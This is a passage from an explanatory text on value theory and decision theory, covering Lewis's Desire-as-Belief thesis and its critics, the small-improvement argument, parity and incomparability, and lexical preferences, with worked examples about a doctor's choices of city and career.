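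Brogan was defining intrinsic value, which leaves out a thing's consequences, and he thought the non-existence of something is never intrinsically good or bad. On this view, a world without some fine painting lacks a good thing, but the lack is not itself bad. Des has no such rule, so when the doctor is 90 per cent sure of her grant, failing to get it is worth −9.

Chisholm and Sosa's rival definition, from 1966, takes as its neutral point an indifferent state of affairs, meaning one that is neither better nor worse than its negation. Something is good if it is better than some indifferent state, and bad if it is worse than one. If Des determines what is better, the two definitions agree in practice, because a proposition exactly as good as its negation must have a desirability of 0, and being better than it means having a desirability above 0. The definitions can disagree if "better" follows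 another rule.

### When both things could be true

Someone who says that having a dog is better than having a cat could have both. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, she may mean that a dog and no cat is better than a cat and no dog. The logicians Sören Halldén, in 1957, and Georg Henrik von Wright, in 1963, made this a general rule:

p is better than q exactly when p-without-q is better than q-without-p.

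The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) explains how von Wright arrived at his analysis of preference by thinking about changes. If someone who prefers a dog to a cat has both, she would rather lose the cat. If she has neither, she would rather gain the dog. In both cases, she is comparing having a dog without a cat to having a cat without a dog.

The rule and Des can give different results for the doctor's grant. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure of renewal, which is worth 10 more to her than refusal. She also has a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize, which is worth 5 more to her than not winning. Neither event affects the probability or the value of the other.

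| Proposition | Des |
|---|---|
| She wins the prize | 4.95 |
| The agency renews her grant | 1 |
| The agency renews her grant and she does not win the prize | 0.95 |
| She wins the prize and the agency refuses her grant | −4.05 |

Des ranks winning the prize above renewal, but the rule ranks renewal higher because renewal without the prize is better than the prize without renewal. The doctor can consistently accept both rankings. The prize would be better news because she does not expect it, but if she could have only one of the two, she would rather have the grant. An analyst who asks her which is better should specify whether the question is about better news or about having only one, though most people would probably assume the second.

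The same numbers are a counterexample to one of Halldén's theorems, that if p is better than q, then not-q is better than not-p. Under Des, the prize is better than renewal, but refusal (−9) is not better than failing to win the prize (−0.05). In another early logic, by Nicholas Rescher, the value of not-p can be minus the value of p. Under Des, this holds only if the agent thinks p is as likely as not, or if p and not-p both have value zero.

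### A move that comes out both good and bad

The prize and the grant are good under both definitions, but the definitions can conflict when the value of one thing depends on another. Suppose the doctor's partner has an 80 per cent chance of having to move to Boston, and the doctor has an independent 50 per cent chance of moving there herself. They would both like to stay where they are, and they hate living apart.

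| | Partner moves | Partner stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor moves** | 5 | −10 |
| **Doctor stays** | −5 | 10 |

Her moving has a desirability of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2, and her staying has a desirability of −2, so her moving is good by the first definition. Her partner's moving is indifferent, because his moving and his staying both have a desirability of 0.

Suppose we combine Chisholm and Sosa's definition with the rule. Her moving without him is worth −10 and his moving without her is worth −5, so her move is bad because it is worse than his, which is an indifferent state. But she is also indifferent to whether a coin lands heads. Her moving without heads is worth 2 and heads without her moving is worth −2, so her move is also good because it is better than an indifferent state.

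The rule puts her move above heads, makes heads as good as her partner's move, and puts her partner's move above hers. These comparisons violate transitivity, so no function can represent them. We can use the rule to ask which of two things she would rather have without the other, but if we take the values from Jeffrey's averages, the answers may not form a ranking.

Von Wright imposed a further condition, that a preference must hold whatever else is the case. The doctor prefers moving to staying if her partner moves, and the reverse if he stays, so by this standard moving is neither better nor worse than not moving. The condition is useful for finding out what she values regardless of circumstances, but it doesn't help her if she has to decide before her partner hears about his job. In *Monadic Value Predicates*, a chapter of the same book, Hansson (2001) therefore allows "good" to be connected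 with different kinds of preference. When the word is used to guide a decision, it is natural to connect it with preferences that guide decisions. In other contexts, a comparison with everything else held equal may be more appropriate.

Some philosophers doubt that "good" can be defined in terms of "better". Gustafsson (2016), in *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'*, notes that earlier definitions ruled out some reasonable theories of value by fiat. A definition can also overrule a person's judgement. The doctor who dislikes all five cities might say that San Francisco is the least bad but that none of them is good, and she would not seem to be misusing the word. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023), in *Detaching Betterness From Value*, gives examples suggesting that one thing can be better than another without being good in any sense. An analyst who wants to know whether the doctor thinks San Francisco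 is good therefore has a reason to ask her directly instead of calculating the answer from her preferences and expectations.

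## Whether desire can be a belief about what is good

Suppose the doctor tells the analyst she is 80 per cent confident that living in San Francisco would be good. If rational people want things exactly as strongly as they believe those things are good, the analyst also learns how much the doctor wants to live there. The analyst would then need no separate value function, because she could work out the doctor's values from the doctor's probabilities.

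David Lewis gave this idea a precise form in 1988 and argued that it contradicts decision theory. For any proposition A, he wrote Å (pronounced "A halo") for the proposition that A is good. His Desire-as-Belief thesis is that, for every rational agent and every A,

Des(A) = P(Å).

Lewis took desirability from Jeffrey's theory and wrote it as V. Because probabilities run from 0 to 1, the thesis requires a desirability scale with the same limits, where 1 means certainly good and 0 means certainly not good.

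### Warm desires and cold ones

Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) opens with a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean concludes that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis sides with the Humeans, who think only desires move us and beliefs merely guide us in satisfying them. He replies that some desires are warm and others cold. You are enthusiastic about having Neiss as a colleague and feel no enthusiasm for hiring the best candidate, but you want both.

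The anti-Humean can answer that the cold desire just is the belief that hiring Meane would be good, or at least that no rational person could have one without the other. Desire-as-Belief expresses that answer numerically. Lewis thought that refuting it would defeat one kind of anti-Humean. Hájek and Pettit (2004) report in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Graham Oddie considered Lewis's argument unsound, but wrote that if it worked, it would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value.

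Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, think much less depends on the desire-as-belief thesis. The thesis concerns what rationality requires, not what moves people, and some Humeans accept that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together. The thesis also would not show that there are objective facts about value. Every proposition of the form "A is good" might be false, and a subjectivist can take "A is good" to mean that A would satisfy the agent's considered desires. Lewis's argument therefore threatens subjectivists too, because if it works, even a perfectly rational person cannot keep her desires in line with her beliefs about what would satisfy her considered desires.

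Actual people's desires often fail to match their beliefs about what is good. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that desires come from an emotional capacity to detect value, and that this explains why some of them resist rational control. On this account, desires respond less to evidence than the view that they are beliefs about reasons implies. An analyst should therefore not expect to calculate a real person's desires from her beliefs, even if the thesis is true of ideally rational people.

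### How updating breaks the thesis

Let A be "I will move to Boston". Lewis's simplest argument, from a second paper in 1996, has four steps:

1. If the thesis is a requirement of rationality, it must hold both before and after the doctor learns something. When she learns A, her probability for Å becomes P(Å given A), so the desirability of A must become P(Å given A) as well.
2. Learning A does not change how desirable A is. This assumption is called Invariance.
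3. It follows that P(Å given A) = P(Å), so A and Å are probabilistically independent.
4. The doctor can learn something that destroys this independence, and the thesis and Invariance then cannot both hold.

Williams (2010) shows where Invariance comes from in *Counterfactual desire as belief*. Jeffrey's average weights each way A could be true by its probability given A. Learning A does not change those weights, because they already suppose A. The average therefore stays the same if the doctor also keeps the same values for the complete possibilities, such as living in Boston with a certain job and certain friends.

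For the fourth step, suppose she starts by giving equal probability to all four combinations of A and Å. A friend who knows both Boston and the hiring committee then tells her that either she is moving there or it would be good if she did. This rules out the combination in which A and Å are both false, and the other three remain equally likely. The last column shows what would happen if the friend instead told her that "she is moving to Boston" and "it would be good if she did" are not both true, which rules out the combination in which A and Å are both true.

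| | Before | After learning "A or Å" | After learning "not both A and Å" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moves and moving is good | ¼ | ⅓ | 0 |
| She moves and moving is not good | ¼ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| She stays and moving would be good | ¼ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| She stays and moving would not be good | ¼ | 0 | ⅓ |
| **P(Å)** | ½ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| **P(Å given A)** | ½ | ½ | 0 |

After the first remark, the desirability of moving is ⅔ under the thesis. If she then learned that she was moving, it would have to fall to ½, which would violate Invariance. The result holds even if the combinations are not equally likely, as long as each has some probability and A and Å are independent at the start. Hájek and Pettit add that weakening the thesis does not avoid the problem. The two probabilities can differ greatly in either direction, so even a rule that desirability is roughly equal or proportional to P(Å) would fail.

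### Supposing that she moves

The conflict arises because Des(A) averages only over the cases in which the doctor moves, while P(Å) also covers those in which she stays. The friend's first remark rules out a case in which she stays, so it changes P(Å) but not Des(A).

To repair this, the philosopher Huw Price proposed in 1989 setting Des(A) equal to P(Å given A). In the table, that probability is still ½ after the first remark, and it would stay at ½ if the doctor then learned that she was moving. Campbell (2017) recounts in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that several critics, including Ruth Weintraub, have similarly replied that Lewis attacked an implausible version of anti-Humeanism and that better versions escape his argument.

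Lewis thought that Price's version, properly spelled out, becomes a thesis he called Desire by Necessity:

Des(A) = P(G given A),

where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. He did not try to refute it, but he called it "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". If every rational agent has the same G, two rational people who start with the same probabilities and receive the same evidence must want the same things. Lewis's intended opponent holds only that each person's desires match her own beliefs about what is good. Campbell answers that different people could have a different G. The doctor's G might be mainly about her family and a colleague's mainly about research, so they could agree on all the facts and still want to live in different cities.

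An analyst could use Price's version without settling that dispute. She would ask the doctor, "Supposing you move to Boston, how likely is it that the move would be good?" But she would still learn nothing from the answer about how good the move would be.

### Which things can someone learn?

Another response is to accept the original thesis but deny that the doctor could learn "A or Å" by itself. Williams distinguishes updating correctly on whatever one learns from being able to learn any proposition. The friend's remark is odd because it combines a fact about where she will live with a judgement about whether living there is good.

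Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe each possible world by a factual part, such as who lives where, and an evaluative part, which settles what is good. If the agent's probabilities for the two parts are independent and she learns only facts, Desire-as-Belief and Invariance can both hold for factual propositions. In the first column of the table, for example, learning that she will move leaves P(Å) at ½.

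The restriction is severe because people usually learn facts that bear on whether some particular thing is good. Suppose the Boston department would hire the doctor only if it were growing. Learning that she will move should then make her more confident that moving is good. Bradley and List say that we should no longer expect Invariance to hold in such cases, so Lewis's premises conflict only where one of them is implausible.

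But Jeffrey's average already includes the department's growth, because the department is growing on the supposition that she moves. Learning that she will move raises P(Å) but need not make the move any more desirable on that average. This case therefore seems to count against the original thesis rather than against Invariance, and Price's version handles it easily.

### Does getting what you want make it less desirable?

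Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance for a different reason, namely that it conflicts with the standard form of Jeffrey's theory. That theory always gives the tautology a desirability of 0, so the desirability of A approaches 0 as the doctor becomes certain of A. Learning A therefore changes A's desirability, unless it was already 0. They add that the same happens if we measure desirability by what someone would give up to make A true. The doctor might accept a lower salary to secure a move to Boston, but once the move is certain she has no reason to give up anything for it.

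Lewis argued for Invariance on the ground that a complete description of a possibility includes what would be good in it, so we need not consult our own opinions to value it. Suppose pain were the only good and we were all about to suffer everlasting agony. Lewis said that this case would be good. Our actual belief that pain is bad makes the case very improbable, but does not change its value. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a description would also have to include whether it is good that the whole description is true. An anti-Humean can accept that there are propositions like "it would be good if it rained tomorrow" without accepting that there are propositions about their own value.

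Even so, Lewis could keep Invariance by fixing the value of each complete possibility and letting the value of the tautology vary. Bradley and Stefánsson mention this option but prefer the standard interpretation, which causes trouble for Desire-as-Belief. On the standard interpretation, everything the doctor is certain of has the same desirability. If desirability also equals her probability that the thing is good, she must be as confident that having her grant is good as she is that having broken her leg is good.

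They reply that only the numbers change. The ranking of possible worlds from better to worse can stay fixed and even be objective, just as moving the zero on a thermometer does not make anything warmer. This defence works if Å means that A is better than expected. But in the ordinary sense of "good", a doctor who becomes certain of her grant does not become less confident that having it is good.

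Causal decision theory offers another way to reject Invariance. It weights outcomes by how likely an act would be to lead to them, rather than by how likely they are given the news that someone will perform the act. In Broome's game with a twin, suppose you think your twin is as likely to be nice as nasty. Being nasty is then worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4 by the causal calculation. If you learned that you would be nasty, you would become 90 per cent sure that your twin would be too, and being nasty would be worth only 1.6. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), include this among the ways an anti-Humean might escape. Williams argues that it gives no general escape, because for someone who is certain how outcomes depend on her acts, the causal weights are ordinary conditional probabilities, and Lewis's proof applies again.

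### If "good" depends on who is speaking

Lewis's proof also assumes that Å remains the same proposition while the doctor's beliefs change. Hájek and Pettit point out that this is false on several theories of ethics. On the view that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, "moving to Boston is good" means that the speaker approves of it, so what the sentence expresses depends on the speaker's attitudes. Similarly, if the right act for someone is the one that produces the most good by her own expectations, then what makes an act right for her changes when those expectations do. The proof then fails, because the proposition that matches her desire after she learns something may differ from the one that matched it before.

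Lewis thought this escape was too easy. On a fixed scale, Boston's desirability for the doctor is still ½ after the friend's first remark, although the probability of the old Å has risen to ⅔. We can restore the match by choosing another proposition with probability ½, such as "this fair coin will land heads", but no one would think she meant that by calling the move good. Hájek and Pettit agree that the new propositions need a suitable meaning, and they think subjectivism and its relatives can supply such propositions.

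However, subjectivism makes disagreement hard to explain. If the doctor says that moving to Boston is good and her partner says that it isn't, subjectivism implies that each is reporting their own attitude, and both reports could be true. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has made a mistake. That would give the couple something to discuss, but they might not accept that their minds work alike, especially about where to live.

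### Being sure that something is good

Another objection does not rely on Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are out sailing when your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard and will drown unless someone saves them. You are 95 per cent certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain about Bob. You also think that saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. By the thesis, saving Ann has a desirability of 0.95, so saving both should have a desirability of about 1.9, which is impossible because the thesis treats desirability as a probability and no probability can be higher than 1.

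"Twice as desirable" has a definite meaning here because the thesis fixes the zero of the scale. If it would certainly be bad for both to drown, you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. This judgement is consistent with the thesis only if you are at most 50 per cent confident that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, and each rescue equally valuable, you could be at most one-sixth confident that saving a particular friend would be good.

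Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that saving Ann is good and 95 per cent sure that saving both Ann and Bob is good. The original thesis then makes saving both only slightly more desirable than saving Ann alone. A defender might accept this and deny that saving both is much better, but then you would have little reason to go back for Bob after pulling Ann out. Switching to causal decision theory does not help, because the consequences of saving both are still about twice as good. The thesis treats how sure someone is that a thing is good as if it were how good she thinks it is.

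Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this confusion by letting goodness come in degrees. Let g₁, g₂ and so on be the possible degrees of goodness of a world, and let G₁, G₂ and so on be the propositions that the world has those degrees. The Desire-as-Expectation thesis is then

Des(A) = g₁ × P(G₁ | A) + g₂ × P(G₂ | A) + ….

Suppose the doctor thinks that if she moves to Boston, there is a 50 per cent chance that things will be good to degree 80, a 30 per cent chance of degree 60 and a 20 per cent chance of degree 10. The desirability of moving is then 40 + 18 + 2 = 60. The case of Ann and Bob causes no difficulty either, because you can be nearly certain that saving Ann leads to a world that is good to degree 1 and that saving both leads to one that is good to degree 2.

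Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this thesis, even though Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is and anti-Humeans deny this. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the formula follows from Jeffrey's averaging rule once we group the ways A could be true by how good they are, since every possibility in a group has the same value.

So we can calculate the doctor's desires from her probabilities if she also assigns probabilities to how good the world would be. We still need a scale for goodness, and we can't use her direct scores because their averages don't match her choices between gambles. An analyst could derive the scale from those choices instead, but would then be using the doctor's preferences to measure goodness rather than deriving her preferences from independent beliefs about it.

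### A similar proof against degrees of goodness

Broome's thesis is about how good the world would be if A were true. People more often make judgements about A itself, such as "moving to Boston would be good to degree 80". If the doctor's probability for this judgement equalled her probability that the world is good to degree 80, given that she moves, her desire for Boston would match her expectation of how good the move would be. This is a generalised form of Desire-as-Belief.

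Broome warned against this assumption because of a result Lewis proved in 1976 about sentences of the form "if A, then B". The argument resembles the one about Boston. Suppose the probability of some proposition S always equals P(G₁ | A). Learning A does not change P(G₁ | A), so it cannot change the probability of S. A and S must therefore be independent whatever the doctor believes. But she could learn "A or S", and given the numbers in the table, A and S would then no longer be independent. No step involves desirability, so rejecting Invariance is not enough to avoid the contradiction.

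Campbell argues that the original Desire-as-Belief thesis already implies an identity of this kind. Let H be the proposition that something good happens. It is trivially good that something good happens, so the thesis gives H a desirability of 1 and its negation a desirability of 0. Averaging then gives Des(A) = P(H given A), which must equal P(Å). Campbell concludes that A and Å are always independent, and that Lewis begged the question by treating Å as a separate proposition that could vary freely. But if Å is an ordinary proposition and all four combinations of A and Å being true or false are possible, nothing prevents the calculation in the table. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis could argue from his result about conditionals that no suitable Å exists, but regards that result as controversial.

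Bradley and Stefánsson try to save the generalised thesis by denying that propositions about degrees of goodness have fixed contents. When the doctor's probability of getting her grant renewed rose from 0.2 to 0.9, the desirability of renewal fell from 8 to 1. On their account, "the world is good to degree 8" was true in the worlds where the agency renewed before the change, but afterwards those worlds are good only to degree 1. The proofs fail because they assume that these propositions stay the same after learning. This also explains how Desire-as-Expectation can hold when Invariance does not. If the contents were fixed, learning A would leave every P(G₁ | A) unchanged, and therefore the expected goodness of A.

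The answer is convincing when only the zero of the scale has moved, but less so when someone changes her mind about what is good. In Bradley and Stefánsson's own example, a voter thinks a Liberal Democrat election victory would be very bad, then hears the party's leader set out its policies and decides it would not be so bad. They say the content of the goodness propositions has changed. The voter would more naturally say she used to be wrong about how bad a victory would be, which requires her old and new opinions to be about the same question.

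Ittay Nissan-Rozen's *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (2015) challenges Desire-as-Expectation directly by proving that the thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson designed their answer for proofs like Lewis's (1976). It would help against Nissan-Rozen's result only if his conditions also require the goodness propositions to keep the same content.

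Hájek offers a proof that a rational update can break the match between the probability of "if A, then B" and the probability of B given A. *A Misleading Triviality Argument in the Theory of Conditionals* (Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz, 2024) argues that this proof counts far too many changes of belief as rational updates. The paper is about conditionals rather than desires, but Williams raised the same doubt about Lewis's argument. If this doubt applies to both arguments, defenders of Desire-as-Belief need an account of which evidence a person could receive, and they would still have to give up the idea that goodness has only two levels.

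## Judgements that leave options unranked or refuse trade-offs

So far the doctor has been able to compare every pair of cities, and some salary could always make up for living in a worse one. But she might be unable to say which of two careers is better, or she might insist that no salary could make up for losing time with her family.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz described someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Suppose the doctor once faced this choice and thought neither career better than the other. If she was indifferent, an analyst could give both careers the same number. The analyst could test for indifference by asking her to imagine that the clarinet career paid $1,000 a year more. An indifferent person should then prefer the clarinet career, but many people in her position would still not think it better than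 the legal one.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. Applied to the doctor, it has three premises:

1. The clarinet career is neither better nor worse than the legal career.
2. The clarinet career with an extra $1,000 a year is better than the same career without it.
3. The clarinet career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the legal career.

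The two original careers are therefore not equally good. If they were, anything better than the clarinet career would also be better than the legal one, which contradicts the third premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Raz and others later applied the argument to value.

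Unlike the coffee drinker who cannot taste one more grain of sugar, the doctor notices the extra $1,000 and would be glad of it. But the money does not help her compare playing music with practising law.

### Ignorance, incomparability or parity

One objection is that one career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, and she cannot tell which. Chang answers with a case in which there seems to be nothing left to find out. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant jasmine tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It would be odd to insist that one of the original drinks tastes better to you and that you can never know which. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that you might have forgotten how the coffee tasted by the time you drank the tea, so Chang suggests comparing two dresses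 you can see side by side.

People have less authority about which career would be better for them than about which drink they like, so Chang also gives a more abstract argument. With a high enough salary the clarinet career would be better than the legal one, and with a low enough salary it would be worse. Chang assumes that adding one dollar to the salary cannot take the clarinet career from worse to better. At some salary in between, then, it must be neither better nor worse. It cannot be equally good at that salary, because 50 cents more would make it better and 50 cents less would make it worse, so a one-dollar difference would take it from worse to better after all. The weak point is this assumption, which resembles the claim that losing one hair never makes anyone bald. Chang denies that the argument depends on vagueness of this kind.

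Raz concluded that such careers are incomparable. Chang thinks this goes too far, because two things might compare in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Now imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to someone with hardly any talent. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. If one small difference in one respect cannot make comparable artists incomparable, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, points out that this argument is also worryingly similar to the one about hairs, since comparability might fade gradually along the series.

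### Vagueness and the logic of "better"

Broome thinks the difficulty arises because "better" is vague. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be indeterminate whether the legal career is better. Chang objects that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, but stipulating that law is better would not answer the doctor's question.

Broome also argued that a vague comparative leaves no room for incomparability. He relied on a "collapsing principle": if the clarinet career is not better than the legal one, and it is not definitely false that the legal one is better, then the legal one is better. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) gives a counterexample to the general form of this principle. Someone is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue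 is certainly no lighter than its original bronze, and it is not definitely false that it is heavier, so the principle implies that it is heavier. By the same reasoning, the statue is lighter than the original bronze and the crown together. It would then include only part of the crown, which is absurd.

Dorr and colleagues nevertheless agree with Broome that nothing is incomparable in this way. They think that one career is better or the two are equally good, though it may be vague which. One of their arguments relies on the apparent truism that a good career is better than one that is not good. Suppose a clarinet career only just counts as good, and the same career with $10 a year less does not. No legal career can then be unranked against both. If the legal career is good, it is better than the worse-paid clarinet career. If it is not good, the better-paid clarinet career is better than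 it. But the small-improvement argument seems just as convincing at this salary as at any other. Anyone who accepts it must either give up the truism or say that the argument happens to fail exactly where careers start to be good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to these arguments and maintains that incomparability is possible.

Dorr and colleagues suggest that the premises seem true because people say "neither is better" when they mean that neither is definitely better. People can also use "equally good" loosely. A hiring committee's chair might call two CVs equally good without believing that one more class of teaching experience would have put either candidate ahead.

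An analyst can represent the doctor's judgements without settling this dispute. Even if one career must be better or the two must be equal, the doctor may have no opinion about which is true, just as she may have no opinion about which of two rivers is longer. However, Dorr and colleagues also apply their view to "likes", so if they are right, a ranking of how much she likes each career would have no gaps.

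### A set of functions

A single utility function ranks every pair of options, so judgements that leave some pairs unranked are usually modelled with a set of functions. One option is at least as good as another if every function in the set gives it at least as high a number. For example, if u₁ gives more weight to income and security, and u₂ to the pleasure of the work, they may rank two jobs in opposite orders, which leaves the jobs unranked.

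| Career | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 60 | 50 |
| Clarinet | 50 | 60 |
| Clarinet with $1,000 more | 52 | 61 |

Both functions rank the better-paid clarinet career above the ordinary one. They give opposite rankings of law and each clarinet career, so the doctor doesn't rank law against either. All three premises of the small-improvement argument therefore hold.

The set also shows how far her indecision extends. If every $1,000 is worth 2 points on u₁ and 1 point on u₂, a $5,000 raise in the clarinet career makes it better than law, and a $10,000 pay cut makes it worse. Between those limits, she ranks neither career above the other. An analyst can therefore ask her for two salaries, one that makes the clarinet career clearly better and one that makes it clearly worse, instead of a single salary that makes the careers equal.

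Robert Aumann studied expected utility without completeness in 1962. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published a theorem that represents incomplete preferences between gambles by a set of expected-utility functions. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) places both results in a longer line of work on such sets.

The number of functions in the set does not measure how torn she is. We could add the average of u₁ and u₂ as a third function without changing any comparison, because the average ranks two options in the same order as u₁ and u₂ whenever they agree. We also cannot tell from the set why she leaves the careers unranked, since ignorance, parity and vagueness could each produce the same table.

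Giving each career a range of numbers, and calling one career better when its whole range lies above the other's, fails if $1,000 improves either career but adding it to one never settles the choice between them. Each improved career's range must lie entirely above the range for the original. The improved version of whichever career had the range with the higher top must then also lie entirely above the other career, so the extra $1,000 would settle the choice, which contradicts the assumption. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* gives a proof that ranges cannot represent parity.

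### Parity as a choice of reasonable preferences

Rabinowicz also uses several rankings, but his are all the rankings that a rational person who knew both options could have, rather than one person's conflicting inclinations. One option is better than another if rationality requires everyone to prefer it, and two options are equally good if rationality requires everyone to be indifferent. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. In the table, u₁ and u₂ could belong to two reasonable people, one of whom becomes a lawyer and the other a clarinettist.

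The model allows many more relations than Chang's four. Someone comparing x and y might prefer x, prefer y, be indifferent or have no attitude. Any combination of these could be permissible as long as at least one is, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possibilities. If the only permissible response is to have no attitude, x and y are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rabinowicz regards the 15 as logical possibilities, some of which might never occur.

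Dorr and colleagues object that the model allows x to be at least as good as y, and y not to be at least as good as x, without x being better than y, as the usual definition of "better" requires. This happens when rationality requires everyone either to prefer x to y or to be indifferent, but permits both responses. In that case x is not better than y, because nobody has to prefer it. In *Value relations revisited* (2012), Rabinowicz accepts that his approach is open to several objections and tries to avoid them by reinterpreting preference.

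To serve as a theory of what is better, the model needs a standard for which preferences are reasonable. An analyst could use the doctor's own standard and record which preferences she would regard as mistakes.

### Choosing without a ranking

With one function, the doctor can choose the career with the highest number, but with u₁ and u₂, no career is at least as good as every alternative. Amartya Sen proposed a weaker test, that no available alternative is better than the chosen one. This test allows both law and the clarinet, and it rules out the ordinary clarinet career only if the better-paid one is available.

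Rules for such cases can give different results when a compromise option is available. Suppose she could also manage an orchestra, which scores 54 on both functions. Neither law nor the clarinet is better on both functions, so Sen's test allows orchestra management. The philosopher Isaac Levi required an option to come first on at least one function, and orchestra management does not. A cautious rule that picks the option with the highest minimum score would select it, because its minimum is 54, while law and the clarinet each have a minimum of 50.

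Doubling u₁ changes none of the preferences it represents, but it can change which option the cautious rule selects. The doubled scores are 120 for law, 100 for the clarinet and 108 for managing the orchestra. The minimum scores are then 50, 60 and 54, so the rule now selects the clarinet. An analyst who uses the rule therefore has to justify putting u₁ and u₂ on a common scale, and the doctor's preferences provide no such scale.

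### Trading down through an unranked option

Critics of incomplete preferences have adapted the argument that people with cyclic preferences can lose money for nothing. Suppose the doctor has a contract for the better-paid clarinet career. She accepts an offer to exchange it for the legal career, since she thinks neither is better. For the same reason, she later exchanges the legal career for the ordinary clarinet career. She now has the career she started with, but earns $1,000 a year less. If she then pays a fee to get the raise back, she ends up with her original contract, minus the fee.

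This argument is weaker than the one against cycles. Someone with cyclic preferences goes against them if she refuses the trade that costs her money, but the doctor could have refused either of the first two trades without going against any preference. People also usually do better in careers they commit to, so a person who keeps switching may have good reasons to stop that have nothing to do with completeness.

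Broome denies that ending up worse off is always irrational. If the doctor changes her mind and disowns her earlier choice, her behaviour makes sense, but endorsing both choices at once would be puzzling. Chang answers that when options are on a par, we can commit ourselves to one and so create a new reason to stick with it.

The doctor could also protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has given up. After leaving the better-paid clarinet career for law, she would have to refuse the ordinary clarinet career, although someone who had always been a lawyer could accept it. If this rule is acceptable, she can avoid the loss without completing her ranking, though defenders of completeness may dislike that it makes her options depend on her past.

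### A bonus in one of two envelopes

Risk creates a problem that a rule about past choices does not solve. In a case based on one by the philosopher Caspar Hare, someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two envelopes gets the legal career and which gets the clarinet career, then adds $1,000 a year to the left envelope. The doctor must choose an envelope without looking inside.

| Coin | Left envelope | Right envelope |
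|---|---|---|
| Heads | Clarinet with $1,000 more | Law |
| Tails | Law with $1,000 more | Clarinet |

She seems to have a good reason to take the left envelope, since each envelope is equally likely to contain either career and only the left one includes a bonus. Yet however the coin landed, she does not think the contents of the left envelope are better than those of the right.

Hare thinks she should take the bonus, and the set of functions gives the same result. The left envelope has an expected utility of 57 on u₁ and 56 on u₂, while the right has 55 on both. The drawback is that she prefers the left envelope while knowing that she would lose that preference if she looked inside both. This could not happen to someone who maximised the expectation of a single function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus about what people in her position should do.

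Comparing outcomes one at a time does not work for such cases when some careers are unranked. The next table shows why, using the rule that one gamble is better than another if its outcome is better on heads and not worse on tails, or the other way round.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clarinet with $1,000 more | Law |
| B | Clarinet | Clarinet |
| C | Law | Clarinet with $1,000 less |
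| D | Law with $1,000 less | Law with $1,000 more |

This rule implies that A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A. It would avoid this cycle if it required "at least as good" instead of "not worse", because a career unranked against law is not worse than law but is not at least as good either. Brian Hedden finds the same fault in a principle for combining what is good for different people.

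### When no amount is enough

People sometimes refuse a trade because they will not compare the two things at all. In another of Raz's examples, someone is indignant when offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have such a relationship, not a sign that the person ranks companionship above any amount of money. He also thinks that someone who accepts the money is not acting against reason.

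A lexical judgement, by contrast, ranks the options. It orders them as a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same. Suppose the doctor ranks jobs by weekly hours with her family and uses salary only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but if hours can vary continuously, no real-valued function represents it.

To prove this, suppose that some function U represents the ranking. For each number of hours h, compare a job that offers h hours and $100,000 with one that offers h hours and $200,000. The second job is better, so U gives it a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different values of h cannot overlap, because a job with more hours and the lower salary is still better than one with fewer hours and the higher salary. Every gap contains a fraction, so each value of h would have a fraction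 of its own. Since all the fractions can be put in a list, all the values of h could be listed too. But the points on a continuous scale of hours cannot be listed, so U cannot exist.

The proof fails if hours come only in whole numbers. With a salary of s dollars, the function

h + s/(s + 100,000)

then represents her ranking, because the salary term is always below 1 and cannot make up for an hour.

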